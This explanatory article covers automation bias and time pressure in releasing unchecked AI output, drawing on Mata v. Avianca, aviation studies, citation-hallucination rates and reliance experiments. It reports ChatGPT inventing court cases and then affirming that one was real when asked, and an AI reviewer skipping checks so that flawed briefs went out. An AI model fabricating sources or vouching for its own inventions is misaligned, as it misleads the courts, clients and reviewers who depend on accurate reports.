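# Time pressure and automation bias in releasing unverified AI output

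## What automation bias is and what it means to release AI output unchecked

In March 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The brief cited several nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The airline's lawyers noticed when they could not find the cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel found that one lawyer had written the brief without a full copy of any of the nonexistent decisions, and that the other had signed it without opening any of the cited cases.

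The brief is an early, well-documented example of people releasing unverified AI output. *Release* is when output starts to affect others, such as when a court receives a filing, a publisher puts out an article, a patient gets a message or code goes live. *Verification* means comparing the output with something independent of the tool that produced it, such as the cited source, the patient's record or a test. It is necessary because language models sometimes present material as fact when it has no basis in any source, called *fabrication* or *hallucination*. The *reviewer* is the person responsible for checking output before release, often the same person who asked for the draft.

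*Automation bias* is one of the best-studied reasons reviewers miss errors. It is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Over-reliance* is a broader term for following AI output more than its accuracy justifies, whatever the reason. Working conditions can contribute to both, including *time pressure*, which is having less time for a task than careful work would take. A *throughput target*, a required amount of output per person or per period, can create that pressure every day, even without a deadline.

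### Origins in the cockpit

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began to study how this affected people's own checking. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays, fly scenarios that contained opportunities for automation-related errors. They used the term for the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information.

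Those errors come in two kinds. A *commission error* is acting on a system's wrong output, such as accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking a typo that the spell-checker didn't underline.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the work with Mosier. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulation, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six.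 The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the unaided group. But the aid also caused mistakes that the unaided group almost never made.

In a follow-up experiment in the same report, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found that adding a second crew member reduced neither commission nor omission errors. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive. Teaching people about the two error types lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The participants were students in a laboratory with nothing at stake, so the size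 of the effects may be different in a newsroom or a hospital.

A related idea is *complacency*, in which people monitor an automated process too loosely because they assume it is working. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated the two as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed one model of attention to explain both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Much office work is done under these conditions.

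Bainbridge (1983) described part of the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, Bainbridge pointed out, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Similarly, a reviewer can tick a sign-off box on an AI draft without reading it closely.) Skills also fade without practice, so operators become less able to step in when needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step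 tasks on their own, and adds that people who delegate a task from the start may never acquire the knowledge they would need to catch a mistake in it.

### From generation to release

AI-assisted work usually goes through several steps before release, whether one person does them all or several people share them. Someone asks a model for output, reads it and perhaps edits it. A colleague or supervisor reviews it, and someone signs, approves or sends it. At any of these points, people may skip the check or do it superficially, for example by reading only for grammar. Each person may also assume that someone else has checked the output.

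The *Mata* record contains all of these. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, normally practised in state courts, and the firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz took ChatGPT for a kind of "super search engine", asked it to argue the client's side and then asked it for supporting cases. ChatGPT returned summaries and excerpts, and Schwartz quoted from them. Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca reviewed it for style, "basically looking for a flow", believing that a colleague of more than twenty-five years did reliable work. A study of automation alone would miss LoDuca's misplaced trust, because it was in a person.

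Two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court also searched, found nothing for several of the citations, and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated.

At some point Schwartz also asked the chatbot whether one of the decisions, *Varghese*, was a real case, and it said yes. This did not verify the case, because the answer came from the same source as the case itself. An *independent check* relies neither on the same tool nor on the assumption that an earlier reviewer did the work. Schwartz did make such a check when he looked for the full *Varghese* decision elsewhere and could not find it. (The testimony leaves unclear whether he did this before filing the brief or before the later submission of excerpts.)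 He explained the result away by supposing that the case might be unpublished or difficult to access. Like Skitka's students, he made a commission error by discounting contrary evidence he had seen.

ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the two lawyers and their firm were fined $5,000 and had to write to each judge falsely credited with a fake opinion. Castel gave heavy weight to the lawyers' conduct after the airline's warning. He wrote in the order that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March.

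### Ignorance, lack of time, and trust

Reports of such incidents tend not to distinguish between three causes. Some people do not know that the tool can fabricate, some know but have no time to check, and some know and have time but trust this particular tool anyway.

Schwartz testified that he believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". This is at least plausible for the original filing, because he had never used the chatbot before and knew of it from press reports and family. Lack of time fits the facts less well, because the court had granted a one-month extension and the brief was filed two days before the new deadline. But ignorance does not explain his later conduct. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that he still believed the cases were real until May, even after the opposing side and the court had both failed to find them.

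People with less to lose have described the other two causes. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. One blamed haste: "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several knew they were not evaluating carefully and thought this reasonable for work that mattered little. One participant said that, when really busy, they might not even notice they had stopped evaluating. Twelve interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that haste and trust are distinct experiences and that one person can have both.

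The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A warning that chatbots invent cases might have stopped Schwartz in February 2023. It would do little for someone who already knows this but has twenty minutes left, and it may not sway someone whose last fifty drafts were fine. That last person is not obviously being foolish, because a run of good drafts is real evidence about a tool, and whether the next check is worth making depends on how much time and effort it takes and how much harm an error would do. Incident reports are a poor guide to which cause was at work, since they often record the explanation a person gave to a judge or an employer, and ignorance is usually the easiest explanation to give.

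### Why generated text is harder to check than an alarm

Participants in Skitka's experiment could detect a false instruction by glancing at a gauge, whereas a reviewer of generated text has to check each important claim against a source such as a law report, a patient's chart or an archive. Skitka's participants also flew the simulator themselves with the help of an aid, while the user of a language model often receives the whole piece of work at once. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) connects this difference with Bainbridge's ironies: the knowledge worker's job moves from producing content to evaluating it, which is itself demanding and which people are bad at sustaining.

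The text also gives the reader few reasons to start checking it. It is fluent, and people commonly take fluency as a sign of competence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that people monitor and question their own reasoning less when they work with AI, particularly when the system appears confident, fluent or competent. A generated draft also looks finished, whereas a colleague's rough draft has gaps and notes to self that show where the writer was unsure. A model can produce an invented citation in the same format as a real one.

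The fake decisions in *Mata* had case captions, plausible panels of judges and docket numbers. Anyone who read *Varghese* closely would have had doubts, since the claimant changes partway through and the opinion stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Someone skimming the opinion would have missed these problems. Some of the authorities cited in *Varghese* were even harder to catch. They did not contain the words quoted or support the point, but they were real cases with correct names and citations, so a reviewer who checked only that each case existed would have passed them.

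Omission errors are harder to notice in text than on an instrument panel. If a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it may still be true, and a reviewer can find the omission only by going back to the notes.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested the effect of visible failure by giving 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent that returned correct code, code with a defect that still passed the automated checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the faulty work when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had done some generic checking that produced no evidence capable of revealing the fault, and some found such evidence but misread it. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but generated text and code frequently fail without obvious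 signs.

### The evidence as of 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The report is the broadest recent assessment, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. Research on older automated systems had established both omission and commission errors in settings such as aviation. For AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite evidence from highly automated tasks and from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and note that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since their previous edition in January 2025.

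Bengio and colleagues single out an experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. These results roughly match the haste and trust that Dissanayake's interviewees described, though labelling data in an experiment is very different from signing a court filing. Bengio and colleagues also report that clinicians who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it, an example of the fading skills that worried Bainbridge.

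The strength and duration of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so no single figure describes how often reviewers approve bad drafts. Proposed remedies include giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them more accountable for decisions, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. Another is *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Bengio and colleagues caution that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on context, and that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so measures that make it less convenient conflict with what users want. Researchers also have little data on how people use these systems in practice and few studies that follow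 users over time, so most of what they know about unchecked AI output in real workplaces comes from incidents that someone caught.

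## What a check costs and when people skip it

Checking a draft takes time now, and the loss it might prevent may never happen. A reviewer who weighs the two should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *T* + *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the draft contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, and *L* is the loss if the error goes out. *T* is the reviewer's time and *D* is the loss from the delay. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, a check finds nine errors in ten, and a released error takes 20 hours to fix. The check saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 hours on average, so it is worth doing if *T* + *D* is less than 1.8 hours.

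*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) uses a similar threshold for a different problem, telling skilled human work from cheap machine output. Few reviewers calculate such a threshold, but the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests that they respond to how much effort a check takes.

*d* depends on the kind of error, and for omissions it is close to zero however long the reviewer spends reading the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on legal AI, points out that a reviewer can find a controlling precedent the tool missed only by redoing the research, so a check that works takes about as much work as doing the job without AI.

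### How likely a 30-citation brief is to contain an error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides useful estimates of *p* for legal citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default model for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations. The researchers checked the resulting case citations, about 8,000 in total, against two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

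If a brief has 30 citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.9343³⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one bad citation is therefore about 87%, and the average brief would contain about two. At GPT-4o's error rate of 1.23%, the chance of at least one would be 31%, and even at 0.5% it would be 14%.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one bad citation makes another neither more nor less likely. They probably aren't, because a model may do well in a familiar area of law and badly in an obscure one, which would concentrate the errors in fewer briefs. If half of all briefs had no bad citations and the other half had them at twice the average rate, about 49% of briefs would contain at least one, instead of 87%, although the average would still be two per brief.

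The number of citations matters as well as the share that are fabricated. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to verify. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports a similar increase in mathematics. Without internet access, open models released in 2026 cited far more references than their 2025 predecessors, so each response contained more fabricated ones even where the fabricated share had not risen.

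GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and the best newer models invent far fewer citations on at least one comparable test. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked every statute section they cited. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%, and at that rate about 6% of briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one invented citation. The worst model, a small open-weight one, invented 53%. These rates for Thai statutes may not carry over to American case law. Progress also looks slower for software package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named, and the best was about level with the best model of 2024.

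A citation can also refer to a real law but fail to support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 models and found that 1.6% referred to a law that did not exist, while 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim. An AI judge sorted the citations, and its flags for bad citations matched the verdicts of a three-person legal team in 91% of cases. A reviewer who confirmed only that each law existed would have caught about one bad citation in thirty. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% right. At that rate, a document with 30 citations would have a 95% chance of including a bad one, again assuming that errors are independent.

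### Why people miss rare errors

If 0.5% of citations were bad, a reviewer would find nothing wrong in six briefs out of seven. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and attempts to reduce it have often failed.

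*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they more readily answered that nothing was there. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably decline, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one. Wandering attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) drew that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people.

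The effect was stronger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. Office reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, so Caruso and colleagues' averages may overstate the problem for them. The tasks were also visual searches, which are more like skimming a draft for something odd than looking up each citation. A lookup gives a definite answer however rare errors are, but a reviewer may stop doing lookups after 200 in a row find no errors. For skimming, *d* probably falls along with *p*, so a better tool reduces the value of the skim by a larger proportion than it reduces the error rate.

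### Deadlines and losses that fall on other people

Whether to check the 30-citation brief also depends on how long the check takes, how likely it is to catch the errors, and how much time a missed error would waste. The figures here are invented for illustration. Opening each case and reading the relevant passage takes four minutes, so a full check takes two hours, and it has a 90% chance of catching every error. If a bad citation reaches the court, the lawyers on both sides and the court's staff lose a total of 40 hours.

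With a week to go, the check delays nothing and *D* is zero. On the last evening, the same two hours may push the filing past the deadline. If filing late is as bad as losing eight hours of work, because it means requesting more time and upsetting the client, the check is now equivalent to losing ten hours instead of two, although the draft is no better than it was a week earlier.

| Error rate per citation | Share of the loss the lawyer bears | Loss the lawyer avoids by checking | Worth 2 hours (no deadline)? | Worth 10 hours (deadline)? |
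|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | All | 31.3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| 6.57% | One fifth | 6.3 hours | Yes | No |
| 0.5% | All | 5.0 hours | Yes | No |
| 0.5% | One fifth | 1.0 hour | No | No |

With the less reliable tool, a lawyer who bore the whole loss would check even on the last evening. A lawyer who bears a fifth of it would skip the check, saving ten hours but creating an expected loss of 31 hours across everyone affected. With the more reliable tool and a deadline, skipping the full check is the right choice even counting everyone's losses, because the check would take ten hours and save five.

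The lawyer could instead check only whether the 30 cases exist under the names given. This might take 15 minutes, and it would expose every kind of error that Liu and colleagues counted. If those were the only errors, the quick check would be worth making in all four rows, provided that it left time to file. So a shortage of time can explain why someone did not read every case, but it explains less well why they did not look the cases up. Liu and colleagues nevertheless document lawyers telling courts that they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations carefully. Courts also sometimes extend deadlines, and the court in *Mata* had already granted an extra month.

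Delay can hurt other people too. A patient waiting for a reply about a symptom bears part of *D*, and a clinic that spends an hour checking each message may do more harm than one that spends five minutes.

When the person who skips a check does not bear the consequences of an error, someone else usually does. Liu and colleagues describe how opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to check citations that were filed unverified. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a general economic model of this problem. Automation keeps getting cheaper while checking still depends on human time, so a growing range of work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify. Each firm can then rationally release that work unchecked, because it keeps the gains and spreads the risk to others. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often firms do this.

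*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed results from an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 25 wrong answers per hundred, so Lijo calculates that it saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes. A consultant who hands over the answer and moves on saves the 11.5 minutes regardless of how long a wrong answer takes to fix.

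Penalties move some of the loss back to the person who decides whether to check. Cao argues that checking survives in law because sanctions and damage to reputation deter lawyers from skipping it, and that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing. Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number that grows each year, and quote a judge who found lighter sanctions "insufficient to deter the conduct". Both accounts could be right, since the count could be growing because more lawyers use AI, even if most of them check. But the count does show that the threat of a penalty has failed to deter many people.

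### When output doubles and review time does not

Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and spends 30 minutes on each of 16 reports. The writers then start using AI and produce 32 a day. If the reviewer still spends 30 minutes on each report, the backlog grows by 16 reports a day and reaches a full week's work after five days. If the reviewer clears the queue every day, each report gets 15 minutes.

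Halving the time spent checking a report can more than double the number of errors that get through. Lijo borrows an assumption from search theory, that each minute of looking reduces the chance that an error is still unfound by the same proportion. If finding an error takes 15 minutes on average, a 30-minute check misses about 14% of errors and a 15-minute check misses about 37%. If the number of reports also doubles, more than five times as many errors go out each day.

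Throughput targets, which some employers now set for programmers, encourage shorter checks. A manager can see a backlog but cannot easily tell that each review took half as long.

The organisation can also leave some work unchecked. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the share that still gets checked. If software can do 20% of the checking and human reviewers have time for half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If software could do all of the checking, the share would stay at 100%. This is one reason for the interest in automated citation checkers, which Liu and colleagues also tested.

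Gan studied how reviewing changed at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as submissions grew. Each paper still got about four reviews, but the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. This is roughly what you would expect if each paper were getting less attention, though Gan's figures cannot show the cause.

### Verification debt

Work that has gone ahead without a check is harder to see than a backlog. Some researchers and engineers call the missing checks *verification debt*. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, define it as the checking that someone must still complete before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim with this debt may still be true, because the debt consists of unfinished work rather than errors. LeadDev, a trade publication for software engineers, quotes one speaker who sees "a massive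 verification debt" in code because people now have more code to verify than they realistically can.

According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, the debt starts when someone builds on an unchecked idea. An idea that stays in a set of notes creates none, provided that everyone can see it is provisional. If a manager copies an AI-generated estimate of demand from the notes into a budget, and a colleague then plans hiring from the budget, a mistake in the estimate affects all three documents. Checking it also takes longer by then, because someone has to work out where the number came from and what depends on it. Both *L* and *T* in the inequality therefore grow while the check is delayed. People also get used to the number, and Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that they can mistake this familiarity for understanding.

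One commentary argues that progress would halt if researchers checked everything. It instead proposes *decision gates*, points at which a named person must either complete the outstanding checks that the next step depends on or openly accept the risk. The commentary does not test this proposal.

### The case for skipping some checks

The best argument for skipping checks is that checking every draft can take more time than it is worth. Suppose 1,000 routine drafts each have a 0.2% chance of containing a serious error and each takes 30 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 500 hours and prevents about two errors, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than 250 hours of work. Preventing a wrong drug dose might well be worth that much, but preventing a clumsy sentence in an internal newsletter clearly isn't. Those 500 hours also could not be spent on drafts that matter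 more.

Lijo calculates the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. In the example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Fixing the error takes ten minutes and releasing it loses 600, so finding it saves 590 minutes. At the start of a check, the reviewer has roughly a one-in-five chance per minute of finding an error if there is one. A minute of checking is then expected to save more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, so a sensible reviewer does not start a check below that rate.

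Above the threshold, the same reasoning implies that a reviewer who knows the error rate and minimises total cost lets errors through at a rate of 0.85% whether the tool is wrong 2% of the time or 20%, because a better tool justifies a shorter check. A better tool therefore saves time, but released work gets no more accurate until the tool is good enough to use without checking. Lijo notes that this result depends on the assumed search curve and holds only approximately if the reviewer stops at the first error found.

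All of this requires knowing the error rate. Lijo calculates that someone must check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Fifty error-free drafts, which might convince most people, are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

Underestimating a tool's error rate also does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks an unreliable tool is ten times better than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, after counting the damage from the extra errors, compared with seven minutes for a reviewer who is ten times too suspicious.

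Lijo tried a version of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs against company filings. The instructions put a price on each lookup and on each released error. When the reviewer knew that 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure, it released no briefs with errors. When Lijo wrongly told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it shows how an efficient rule for skipping checks lets errors through when it relies on an outdated error rate.

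Error rates can change without the user doing anything. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were each, at different times, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Someone who carefully measured the citation error rate in mid-2024 and still relied on that figure at the end of 2025 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about five.

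## What time pressure does to people who use AI advice

A deadline makes it harder to spare time for checking AI advice, and it can also change how well people check it. Someone in a hurry may look at less of the evidence, give more weight to the tool's advice, or judge worse than usual. Researchers have studied this mostly by giving people sometimes-wrong advice under a time limit and recording what they do with it. The results seem to conflict, partly because many of the experiments mix these three effects. Relying on a good tool may be the right response to worse judgement, but people who stop looking at the evidence will miss the tool's errors.

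### Pathologists on a ten-second countdown

The experiment closest to professional work is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate routinely, because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI system's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

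The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI. Without the countdown, their average error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2. Time pressure therefore increased the average error by 1.7 points when the experts worked alone and by only 0.5 with the AI, but the experiment was too small to show that the AI reduced the effect of time pressure. The AI round also always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

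Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the proportion that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. They counted the cases in which an expert was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, but on the wrong side when given an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone followed correct advice to the correct side.

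The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice misled experts at a higher rate than 7%. But some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 26% one day might say 24% two weeks later, and no group judged the images twice without advice, so we don't know how often that happens.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. They occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases looked larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With so few cases and such widely scattered errors, the gap could easily be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report it only as a description of their sample.

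### How much weight people give to advice

Counting reversals misses anyone who moves towards wrong advice without crossing the threshold. A finer measure is the *weight of advice*, which expresses how far a person moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. Staying at 20% would give a weight of 0, adopting the AI's 40% would give 1, and moving away from the advice to 10% would give −0.5.

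Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that lies between 0 and 1. It divides how far the person's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. For anyone who ends up between their first estimate and the advice, the score is the same as before. But the pathologist who dropped to 10% now scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like mild reliance on the advice even though this person moved away from it.

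On this variant, the mean weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The increase was statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that heavier reliance may explain why the errors in the overturned cases were larger under pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the mean weight experts gave the AI's advice in those cases was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. If the expert and the AI were 30 points apart, the extra weight of 0.07 would move the final estimate by about two points, and even if they were 100 points apart, the estimate would move by only seven. The errors were 8.4 points larger, so on these averages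 the extra reliance explains only a small part of the difference. Chance and poorer judgement by the experts could account for the rest.

### People look at less of the evidence

Weight of advice measures how far someone's final answer moved toward the advice, but not whether they looked at the evidence. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much people looked by hiding X-ray images of bags behind a grey screen. Their 45 participants, all novices, used a mouse to move a small window across each image and search for a gun or a knife, while software recorded how much of the image they uncovered. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. For half of the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated in advance whether there was a threat.

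Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds to 83.7% with five. Most of the drop came from missed weapons. The detection rate fell by 9.4 percentage points, while the rate of correct answers on harmless bags fell by 4.0. When a bag contained no weapon, people under time pressure searched less of the image before stopping. When it did contain one, they searched about as much of the image, but faster. People who received advice from the aid also stopped searching harmless bags sooner.

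Participants knew that failing to answer in time counted as "no threat", so some of the misses may have been unfinished searches. Similarly, offices often send out a draft if nobody objects before the deadline.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a second study by the same laboratory, used a more accurate aid. Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image. Participants again searched less when they were short of time and when they had the aid. Time pressure made them worse at finding targets without the aid, but not measurably worse with it. Rieger and Manzey infer that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. This worked because the aid was usually right, and as long as an aid is usually right, accuracy scores do not show that someone has stopped looking. Even so, people using the aid did worse than it would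 have done alone, regardless of how much time they had.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

When the advice appears also matters. In two luggage-screening experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In the first experiment, the aid's advice appeared before the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance both with and without the aid. In the second, the advice appeared after the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance only among people working without the aid. Other differences between the two experiments might have contributed to the different results.

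*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders in one experiment. The 316 participants treated a series of fictional sick aliens, using each patient's symptoms and a set of rules to choose the best of several medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw a 60-second countdown for each patient, which turned red at zero but let them continue. The study measured over-reliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

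With the timers, over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% when the advice came with the puzzle, and from 36% to 44% when people had to give their own answer first. A likely reason is *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people with little time may stop early, which leaves them close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues that fits this account. People who had to hurry when deciding whether to revise their own answer usually relied on the AI less, because hurrying led them to keep the answer they already had.

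Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed more bad recommendations than people who answered before seeing it, but they were faster and did about as well overall, since most of the recommendations were good. They scored 74% and took 41 seconds per puzzle, while those who answered first scored 76% and took 55 seconds. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

### When relying on the tool is the better choice

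Time pressure makes people less accurate on their own, which is a good reason to rely more on a tool that the clock does not affect. If a person's errors and a tool's errors are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the tool is

*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the person's errors and *t* is the typical size of the tool's. If both are usually off by 10 points, the best weight is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. If hurrying raises the person's typical error to 15 points, the best weight becomes 225 ÷ 325 = 0.69, although the tool is no better than before.

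The same formula can show whether Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists relied on the AI too much. The countdown made their unaided errors about 13% larger. If their weight of 0.48 was exactly right when they had plenty of time, that change alone would raise the best weight to 0.54, which is the weight they actually gave. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows whether 0.48 was right or whether the errors were independent. But the increase is no larger than a sensible person might have chosen, so it is weak evidence of a bias.

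In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Before seeing the system's answer, they were right about 63% of the time after a two-second look and 68% after a ten-second look. Their final answers were right 77.6% and 79.8% of the time, so the advice removed more than half of the gap between the short and long looks.

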